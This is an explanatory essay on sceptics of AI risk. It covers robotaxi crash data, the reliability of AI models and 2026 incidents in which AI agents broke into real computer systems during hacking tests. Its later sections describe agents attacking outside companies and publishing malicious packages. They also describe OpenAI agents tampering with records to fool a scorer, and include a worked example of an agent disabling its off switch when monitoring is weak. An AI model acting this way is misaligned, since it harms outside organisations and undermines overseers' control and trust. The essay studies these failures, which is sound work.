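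Cummings had reached a much less favourable result. She told The Deep View that she had analysed Waymo's California data and found its cars "at best" on par with Uber and Lyft drivers, who crashed four to six times as often as the average driver. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a crash. California requires companies testing automated cars to report damage of any amount, including scrapes that few human drivers would report. Teoh and colleagues left out 78% of the crashes in their federal sample for that reason. Cummings also used earlier data, from when Waymo had driven far fewer miles.

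Even then, she said that Waymo had been "pretty safe" and deserved credit for it. She asked only for a car "slightly better than your average human driver". Waymo's cars now comfortably meet that standard on the city streets that IIHS studied.

### Do they get hit from behind twice as often?

Cummings wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars seemed to have "roughly twice the rate" of rear-end collisions that human drivers have, and she suspected phantom braking was the cause. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, her study found that nearly half of the self-driving cars' crashes were rear-end collisions, about twice the figure for human drivers. Goodall had noticed a similar pattern in earlier data, in which another vehicle hit the automated one from behind in 73% of automated vehicles' crashes.

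These figures are shares of all crashes, and a share can double while the number of collisions per mile falls. The IIHS study contains a clear example:

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Hit from behind in a two-vehicle crash, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Hit from behind, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |

Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers' cars. These crashes still made up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers', because the gap between Waymo and human drivers was even larger for other kinds of crash. For example, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

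The 40% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% lower than the human rate to 3% higher. Waymo's larger data set also shows a reduction, with 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Neither data set fits a doubling of the rate, which is how most readers would have understood Cummings's sentence. She may have been right about other companies' cars, but nobody can calculate their crash rates without their mileage.

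Phantom braking is a real problem. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues judged the automated car to be the likely main cause of about 13% of front-to-rear crashes, but it was the car behind in only about 6%. So in a few crashes, the automated car was in front and seems to have caused the collision, perhaps by stopping without good reason. Federal investigators have also looked into phantom braking by Zoox, a company that runs driverless taxis.

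### What crash rates leave out

A driverless car can cause harm without hitting anything. Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025. If a patient had died because an ambulance was stuck behind one of them, Waymo's statistics would not have included the death, though they would have included a collision if another vehicle had run into the car. Cummings had warned in 2023 that such a death might turn the public against the technology.

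The power cut also affected the whole fleet at once. Human drivers make far more mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. A low crash rate on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence about how the fleet will handle rare events that affect every car, such as a power cut or a faulty software update.

The evidence also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, where it has driven relatively few miles, and none of the cities in its data gets much snow. Cummings complained in 2021 that driverless cars could not work reliably in snow, and these figures don't test that claim. At the end of 2024 she called driverless freeway travel the real test of whether the technology could succeed everywhere, and predicted that Waymo would not pass it.

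She has continued to find faults in driver-assistance systems. In her latest experiment, which she described to Physics Today in September 2026, cars drove themselves towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph on a test track. Her team repeated the test a couple of hundred times and found that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. In the interview she did not name the system or say how often it failed.

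Other researchers found a stranger failure in automatic emergency braking, a feature Cummings considers a "must-have". They dressed a dummy in different clothes and drove cars towards it at 25 mph. According to Streetsblog USA (2025), a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy every time it wore reflective strips, however well lit the road was. Road workers wear such strips to be easier for drivers to see. But a Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial except one, so the defect is specific to particular products and not inevitable in cars with computer vision.

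### How many miles are enough?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a car company needs an enormous number of miles to show that its cars cause fewer of them. Suppose the true death rate is r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, a company must drive far enough that cars with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

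e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ r

For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance, n, is about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the recent American range as about 1.1 to 1.4, slightly above that rate. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, about 224 million miles would be enough. A single death raises the requirement at the 1.09 rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

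Cummings gave a similar figure, telling The Deep View that a fair comparison with human drivers required about 250 million miles. Waymo has since passed that total, but it says it still has too few miles to report deaths separately from serious injuries. IIHS found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles it studied, but that is weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million, so cars no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

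However, Cummings was wrong to conclude that no real statistical comparison was possible without 250 million miles. The mileage needed depends on how common the event being compared is. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 75 injury crashes in those 50 million miles. They had 14, plus seven in which the severity was unknown. Luck is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference.

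The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but Waymo regularly changes its software and combines the miles driven by different versions. Restarting the count after each update would be stricter, but the company would never finish before the next update. Road statistics can confirm that a fleet has been safe, but they can't show that a new version is safe before its release. Developers need other evidence for that, such as simulations, closed-course tests and the kind of hazard analysis Leveson recommends.

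### How small errors add up

Driving requires a long series of decisions, and so does much of the work that companies now give to AI agents. If a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of finishing the task (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming mistakes are independent. At 99.99% per step, its chance is about 99%.

Sceptics can use the first number to explain why an AI model that looks impressive in a short demonstration fails at a long job. But the second shows that raising the success rate on each step by less than one percentage point, which few users would notice in conversation, can turn an agent that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds.

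Error correction can have much the same effect without making the individual steps more reliable. Suppose the 99% agent checks its work after each step, notices 90% of its mistakes and gets one more try at those steps. It now leaves a mistake in about 0.11% of steps instead of 1%, and completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. If it notices 99% of its mistakes, it succeeds about 98% of the time. (These figures assume that it never rejects correct work and that the second try is as good as the first.)

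Checking does not help if the agent can't recognise its mistakes, and trying again does not help if it makes the same mistake each time. Some mistakes, such as collisions, cannot be undone.

Engineers face a similar problem with computer vision. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling test. But safety standards can require a critical subsystem to fail less than once in a billion. The report calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone" and concludes that engineers must design the rest of the system to cope with uncertain perception. They can combine cameras with radar and laser sensors, or make a car slow down and leave more space around an object it does not recognise.

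The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a car does not depend on one picture. Its various sensors may detect a pedestrian hundreds of times before the car reaches them, and most single errors do no harm. Persistent errors are the danger, as when Uber's software kept misjudging Elaine Herzberg's path for more than four seconds. Waymo's record suggests that good engineering can make a car fairly safe even though its neural networks are far from perfect.

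### Capable but inconsistent language models

An AI model is capable of a task if it can succeed at least some of the time, and consistent if it succeeds every time. If a model answers a question correctly on 90% of tries, and the tries are independent, it has a 99.99% chance of being right at least once in four tries but only a 66% chance of being right all four times. The first number matters to a mathematician looking for one good idea, while the second matters more to a hospital using the same model to check every prescription.

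In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. To pass the strictest test, a model had to answer each version four times and get all 16 answers right.

The researchers tested 18 models. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed the strict test on only 86% of the groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. Some smaller models did far worse, with the lowest passing 19%, but they too nearly always got at least one answer right in each group.

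The researchers kept an easy question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, so the results do not show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Individual volunteers answered the original versions of the questions correctly 91% of the time, less often than the best models, although nobody tested whether the volunteers would give the same answers again.

People and AI models made different mistakes. In the larger pool from which the researchers chose the final questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. This makes overtrust more likely, because someone who has watched a model solve a hard logic problem will naturally expect it to count objects correctly.

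The results also show why the calculation for 100 steps is too simple. If the best models' mistakes had been independent, a model with 97% accuracy would have got 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Trying again can help only with the second kind.

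Asking a different model to check the answer may also help less than it seems, because two models with the same weakness are not independent safeguards. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, even though the models came from three different companies.

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped a lot with symbols and numbers but very little with pictures. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the strict test fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions and by three on visual ones. Computer vision was Cummings's main example of immature AI in 2021, and it remains a weakness even in models that excel at mathematics.

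### What AI could do by late 2026

The same paper cites results at the opposite extreme. AI helped prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and made progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A program called Lean checked the Riemann proof line by line. By late 2026, AI agents were also often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

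An AI model that miscounts coffee mugs can still help prove a famous theorem because Lean, the software that checks the proof, is an almost ideal way to catch errors. Lean rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before, so the model can fail thousands of times and needs to succeed only once. The model's inconsistency makes the work take longer and use more computing power, but it does not make the finished proof less certain. People still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one they meant to prove.

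In software, a programmer or an agent can run tests and fix whatever fails, but tests do not catch every mistake. Many other kinds of work, including much of medicine and management, have nothing comparable to Lean, so progress in mathematics is not a reliable guide to how well AI will do in those fields.

### Which of the 2023 descriptions are out of date?

Cummings's description of ChatGPT as an "unquestionably narrow" form of AI is the most obviously outdated claim. A narrow system handles one kind of task, whereas a single leading model in 2026 can write software, read charts and work on unsolved mathematical problems. Such models are no longer narrow, though they may still fall short of AGI, depending on the definition.

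She also called ChatGPT "basically a statistical pattern-matching tool". This is a defensible rough account of how a language model works, but a poor guide to what one can achieve, because nobody can find the proof of an unsolved problem by matching it to a proof in the training data. Her description does fit some of the errors that Kelly and colleagues saw. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

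She also claimed in IEEE Spectrum that language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough. The evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic's models got a question wrong, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative answer in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Most wrong answers therefore came with neither. The researchers did not check how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so these figures do not show whether a model's doubts are a useful warning.

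Cummings can fairly reply that the mathematical results don't test the ability she doubts most. That ability is expertise, which in her four-level scheme means handling situations full of uncertainty. A mathematical problem contains very little uncertainty once someone has stated it precisely.

Waymo's record is harder for her to explain, because city streets are full of surprises. She told The Deep View about a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco intersection, who she said was certainly not in any car's training data. Waymo has now driven 82 million miles in the Bay Area, and it reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers have. A car that slows down for anything unfamiliar may be safe enough without understanding what a juggler is doing, which suggests that a machine needs less human-like judgment than she supposed, at least for driving in cities.

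In the same interview she predicted that hallucinations would be the "number one showstopper" for both self-driving cars and language models. A car hallucinates, in her sense, when it sees something that is not there or misreads a scene, for example because of a police car's flashing lights. So far hallucinations have stopped neither technology. Her narrower claim, that developers cannot guarantee a correct answer, has held up better, since none of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* was right every time. She never said that this made the systems useless. Even if engineers never got a car's cameras to cope with flashing lights, she suggested, the car could recognise a fire engine by its shape or by a radio signal, pull over until it had gone, and then carry on.

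## Why do sceptics doubt that an AI system would take control?

Some sceptics doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to take control. Others think that a machine has no aims of its own, so the danger must come from the people who build and use it. Both doubts became harder to hold in their simplest form in 2026, when several AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests. The models Anthropic investigated broke in even though they showed no goal beyond their task and some of their reasoning was absurd.

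### Nancy Cooke: AGI is impossible

Cooke was one of ten human-factors researchers who answered the same questions about AGI in 2023, and she rejected the questions' premise. She wrote that AI and people are "intelligent in different ways" and that nobody can replicate a human being in a machine, just as people cannot replicate a computer's memory or a dog's sense of smell.

She may well be right that AI will never think as people do, but most definitions of AGI require only that a system match people's results, by any method. Chess programs work very differently from human players and have beaten the best of them since the 1990s. A takeover also would not necessarily require AGI.

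Cooke also asked why anyone would want AGI. She would rather have narrow AI that does dull, dirty or dangerous jobs, or that adds to what people can do. Someone who fears a takeover could agree with all of this. It is a reason not to build AGI, but companies are trying to build it.

Even if they succeeded, Cooke wrote, the risks would be "no different than the risks of any technology". Her examples were guns, planes and social media, which people can use for good or evil. That description fits guns better than planes, because most deaths in plane crashes are accidental, and preventing such accidents is a large part of her profession's work. AI agents also differ from guns and planes because they choose many of their own steps. An agent given a harmless task can pick a method the user would have forbidden.

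### Catherine Burns: "the risk is us"

Catherine Burns, who holds a research chair in human factors and healthcare systems at the University of Waterloo, answered the same questions. She listed several fears about AGI, including that it might change its own goals or manipulate political and military systems. She then wrote, "Technology is not the risk; we are the risk," and she called AGI "a wake-up call to get our humanity in order". An AGI would learn without supervision, and she thought the threat depended on what it learned and from whom, not on the unsupervised learning itself. It would almost certainly learn from people, and might pick up their racism or their kindness.

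Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they can repeat the prejudices in it. But they also learn by trial and error, as developers reward them for completing tasks, so they can discover methods that nobody showed them. The coin-collecting agent failed because its practice levels were too similar, and better human behaviour would not have fixed that.

Burns could reply that people designed those levels, so the risk still comes from people. That is true, but in this broad sense it is also true of a nuclear meltdown. It tells us who is responsible, but not how likely a disaster is or whether anyone could stop it. Burns did not claim that AGI would be safe. A system that learned from the human record would encounter many examples of people seizing power.

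### Does a machine need a will to seek control?

Another objection is that talk of a machine's goals is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to things that lack them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf responded that using terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" encourages groupthink. People who use them, she wrote, cannot tell autonomy from "faulty reward functions in AI on a task it was directed" to do.

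A reward function is the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training. If the rule is faulty, the model learns to do something its developers did not want, which is a standard explanation of misalignment. So Khlaaf's description could be correct and the behaviour just as worrying. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended. He did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

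Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a blunter version of the objection, from readers who argued that agents have no agency, so there is nothing to worry about. The writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed that attributing intentions to models can excuse the people who built them. But he replied that a laboratory can be responsible for a model it does not fully control. A car owner who leaves the handbrake off is likewise responsible for a car they are not controlling.

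The main theoretical reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system reason to take the same few intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that is told to make paper clips and uses up the Earth's resources making them. It would harm people because they are in the way or made of something useful, not because it hates them.

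Some invented numbers show why no human-like will is necessary. Suppose that an AI agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and that there is a 10% chance of someone switching it off first. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is:

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

If the software disables the switch, its chance of completing the task goes up to 90%. Software that picks whichever action is more likely to complete the task will therefore disable the switch. This calculation doesn't involve a fear of death, and it doesn't depend on what the task is, so the result is the same for making paper clips and for curing a disease.

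The result can reverse if there is a probability *d* that people will notice the tampering and stop the agent for good. The chance of success after tampering is then 0.9 × (1 − *d*). If *d* is 20%, this is 72%, and the agent does better to leave the switch alone. Tampering improves the agent's chances only if *d* is below 10%. Good monitoring can therefore deter such an agent from tampering, but only while the agent is likely enough to get caught, and a more capable agent may be harder to catch.

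Instrumental convergence explains why an AI system might have a reason to resist control, but the argument has limits that its supporters sometimes overlook. It applies to software that compares actions by their consequences, and a language model may do that only some of the time. Developers can also train a model to allow itself to be switched off, or give it short tasks that leave it little to gain by resisting. And seeking a bit more computing power is very different from seeking power over humanity, which for most tasks would take far more effort than it was worth. Whether a particular system will resist control depends on how its developers trained it and what it can do without being stopped.

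Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts who were least worried about AI tended to know least about such concepts. This does not show that learning about them would change anyone's mind, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool, much as Cooke does, and the other seeing it as an uncontrollable agent, but 78% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field did not specifically sample human-factors researchers, so his results can't show how common either view is among Cooke's colleagues.

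### Would AI still need people?

An AI system that set out to eliminate humanity would first have to be able to run without it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues point out that AI depends on people to mine metals, build power stations and lay cables. All four are AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, and not human-factors experts. They do not call extinction by AI impossible, but they think a superintelligent AI would recognise its dependence on people and try to preserve them. They argue that doing without people would require a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, and that people could intervene at each major step.

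Richards and his colleagues themselves rely on a form of instrumental convergence, because they assume that an AI system would protect whatever it needed, including people. But a system could keep people alive without leaving them in charge, just as kings ruled the farmers they depended on for food. Dependence on people is therefore a better argument against extinction than against takeover, and it holds against extinction only until machines can do the work the system needs people for.

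The checkpoints also help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. A company that has just automated a mine or a chip factory will probably see it as a success. Richards and colleagues consider whether AI would manipulate people into building what it needed. They recommend dealing with existing manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That is sensible, but human-factors research gives little reason to expect training alone to be enough.

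### How unlikely must a catastrophe be before people can ignore it?

A sceptic might accept all these replies and still consider a takeover very improbable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that this is not enough to justify ignoring the risk. He starts from a safety rule that he says applies "from aviation to zoo-keeping": the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

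Price suggests the accident rate in commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is around one in ten million per flight. This is far stricter than the one in 100,000 that NASA's managers claimed for the space shuttle, whose engineers thought one in 100 was more realistic.

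Price's limit is hard for a sceptic to meet. A sceptic might be 99% sure that AGI is impossible, and think that if it did arrive it would have only a 1% chance of destroying humanity. These percentages are invented and are not Cooke's. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a thousand times Price's limit. Someone who correctly thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore still be wrong to conclude that nobody needs to work on preventing it.

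The comparison with flying is imprecise because Price does not say what corresponds to a flight. One in ten million could be the risk from each new AI model, from each year, or from the whole future of the technology. If companies released 1,000 powerful models and each carried that risk, the total would be about one in 10,000. Aviation can also continue despite three serious accidents a year, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction. As Leveson's criticism of risk assessment suggests, nobody could measure risks this small for a new technology, so nobody could show that AI met the standard.

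Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If a bad enough outcome justified action no matter how unlikely it was, people could end up devoting themselves to one remote danger after another. They note that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could certainly cause mass extinction.

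Price's rule does not go that far. It still takes account of probability, and it covers when a danger deserves attention, not how much money to spend on it. He also wants people to listen to experts, which rules out most imaginary dangers. Leading AI scientists have warned about existential risk from AI, while no comparable experts are warning about an invasion of dragons. Price was criticising an editorial in the journal Nature that had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering, not anyone in human factors. Richards and colleagues support some research on existential risk and object only to making it a global priority, so they and Price may disagree less than their titles suggest.

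Human-factors researchers could also object that false alarms do harm. Price gives the example of an emergency room, where staff accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. But people who hear too many may stop responding to them, and concern about false alarms led Uber's engineers to build a delay into the braking of the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Investigating possible dangers on weak evidence works best when stronger evidence is required for sounding the alarm.

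### Can an unreliable system carry out a long plan?

Cummings views AI as brittle pattern matching, and it follows from this view that AI is probably too incompetent to take control. Taking over would be a long and difficult project against intelligent opponents, and a system that makes errors as basic as miscounting coffee mugs seems unlikely to manage it.

How much an agent's mistakes matter depends on whether it can recover from them. It can rewrite a faulty program, but a mistake that alerted people to a takeover attempt could end the attempt. Suppose a plan had 20 steps at which a mistake would reveal it. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time would have a 36% chance of staying hidden throughout. At 99%, the chance would be 82%. Incompetence offers some protection, because early attempts by weaker systems would probably fail publicly and put people on guard.

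That protection depends on somebody noticing the attempts. It also does not prevent serious harm that falls short of a takeover, as four incidents at Anthropic showed.

### The 2026 break-ins

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during exercises that an outside company had built to measure the models' hacking skills. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected.

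| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic found this case later and has studied it less closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
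| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Explained the signs away and kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system when it could not reach its target | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a copy, but stopped when it later discovered its mistake |

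Mythos 5's run is a small example of instrumental convergence. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Phone numbers cost money, so it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. None of this worked, and it eventually found a free email service. Nobody had given the model a goal of getting rich, and it stopped looking for money once it no longer needed any. It sought resources because its task seemed to require them, as the theory predicts. The theory also makes the more alarming prediction that a system will resist being switched off. That did not happen in these cases, and in some of them Claude itself tried to stop the task.

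The same run shows how a system can be foolish and effective at once. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account published in July, describes some of Mythos 5's reasoning. The model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The date was correct, but the model took it as proof that someone had staged everything. Better reasoning might have prevented the attack, so in this case the model's incompetence made it more dangerous.

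Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which counts against the claim that these systems cannot carry out extended plans. However, according to the July account, the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one. A takeover would be much harder, because governments and companies defend their most important systems better and would respond once they knew they were under attack.

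Developers might not notice a dangerous system for some time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected anything, and one of the four incidents dated from January but did not come to light until August. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anyone who expects developers to stop a dangerous system has to account for these months of delay.

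### Misconfiguration or recklessness?

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software and equipment around a model. On this reading, the company told Claude to attack something, gave it false information about its surroundings and left it a way out, and Claude did what a participant in such an exercise is supposed to do.

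By September the company thought it had too readily accepted the models' own accounts of what they believed. It had now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm.

The best evidence for the change of mind came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through its run and altered what it saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the history of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. So the model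 could often interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

The misconfiguration alone doesn't easily explain these results, or why models behaved so differently in similar conditions. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The exact figures mean little, because the software running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right whenever they concluded that the situation was fake. But every model faced the same test, so an open internet connection can't account for the difference.

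The models were only part of the cause. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, nobody was watching closely enough to stop them, and the attacks on outside systems could not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that it had no authorisation to attack the real company, it went ahead much less often, so a sentence or two in the original instructions might have prevented that incident.

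Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up honestly. Staff found the other version much more usable. Its safety test scores were slightly worse, but within the variation the company had seen before, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's reckless behaviour. An investigator trained by Leveson would want to know about that decision as well as the faulty connection, because blaming a reckless model can be as incomplete an explanation as blaming a distracted driver.

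"Reckless" is also a word that normally describes people, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. But Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence of real harm became stronger, and that practical finding does not depend on settling the disagreement.

None of the four incidents was a takeover or an attempt at one. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the assigned task, and no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

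A supervisor who relies on a system's account of its own actions can miss a serious problem even if the system is not trying to hide it. When Anthropic tested an automatic monitor on the record of Mythos 5's run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. After researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which included repeated claims that everything was simulated, it flagged about 50%.

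### What have the critics said about the incidents?

Cummings does not appear to have commented on the break-ins, and Cooke and Burns gave their answers three years before the break-ins happened. Khlaaf has discussed them at length, but mainly OpenAI's incident, which was worse in several ways. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that some agents tampered with records of their actions to fool an automatic scorer.

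In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Khlaaf, who once worked at OpenAI, said the company had built agents to attack computer systems, given them an impossible task and failed to monitor them, so it should not have been surprised by the result. She thought the agents' talk of working together might have come from old hacker message boards in their training data, and said a proper investigation would examine that data and the rewards used in training. She also argued that stories about rogue machines let OpenAI avoid responsibility while presenting its models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable". Lawfare similarly complained that OpenAI's disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence or a misconfigured test environment.

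Khlaaf has good reason to hold the company responsible. But she also told PBS that "we control them and we build them", and building a system does not guarantee control over it. OpenAI could have controlled its agents better and did not. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but still regards it as a misaligned AI going rogue. OpenAI had asked for answers to a test and had presumably not thought to forbid breaking into another company to get them. The incident also counts against the idea that such systems need a person to guide every step. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations.

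Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", meaning a takeover that would begin with agents gaining control of the AI company. Khlaaf completely disagreed when PBS read her the remark. She said the investigators had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and had speculated too much from them. Anthropic's retreat from its July account gives some support to her caution about written reasoning. Cotra's percentage is also hard to interpret, since nobody knows how much further agents would have to go to take over. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), which does call the system rogue, notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The company could still switch off the machines they were running on.

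Khlaaf accepted that people could build AI in a way that had a "runaway and catastrophic effect", but said the cause would be negligence and not the machine's intelligence. A nuclear reaction can also get out of control, she told PBS, as it did at Chernobyl, without the power plant being superintelligent. Someone who fears a takeover could agree about the negligence but add that a capable AI agent, unlike a reactor, looks for a way around the people trying to shut it down. Khlaaf said that while at OpenAI she had argued for regulation as strict as that of the nuclear industry. She did not expect a takeover, but told colleagues that if they did, they should regulate AI that strictly.

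## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harm?

Experiments suggest that reading about AI causing human extinction doesn't make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But Khlaaf and other critics are also concerned that talk of extinction could draw officials' limited time and funders' limited money away from present harm, and that AI companies may find the subject convenient. There is less evidence on these concerns.

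### Khlaaf's complaint

According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, when the company was working out how to assess the risks of its coding tool Codex. She has also worked on safety audits for nuclear power plants, the journalist Christiane Weihe notes in a profile, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*.

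In October 2023, Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, called doomer theories "a distraction tactic to make people chase an infinite amount of risks". ("Doomer" is a mostly dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well wipe out humanity.) The journalist Julia Angwin quoted her in *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind* to support a complaint that regulators were preoccupied with far-off disasters while self-driving cars were already causing harm.

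People who call talk of extinction a "distraction tactic" are claiming both that it distracts people and that someone intends it to. It could distract people even if everyone who warned of extinction was sincere, and a company could try to distract people with it and fail.

Two years later, Khlaaf and her colleague Sarah Myers West made a more detailed argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing the established meaning of safety with a vaguer one.

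Chauncey Starr was a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the field of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

Engineers can turn a limit like this into a target for each protective device. A device at safety integrity level 1 may fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, and a device at level 4 no more than one time in 10,000. If a plant needed an emergency shutdown once every ten years, a device that only just met level 1 would allow an accident about once a century, and one that only just met level 4 would allow one about every 100,000 years.

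Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have nothing comparable. The companies often use "safety" to mean that a model has the goals its developers intended or lacks dangerous abilities. In their frameworks, they make claims such as "a model will not cause a 'large-scale catastrophe'" without defining such a catastrophe or specifying how unlikely it must be. A traditional safety case argues that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to produce the limits.

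Khlaaf and West also object to general tests of AI models. Aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on a set of puzzles is not evidence that a model can pick out military targets. They fear that officials who believe the United States must win an AI race will put such models into weapons that would fail ordinary military standards.

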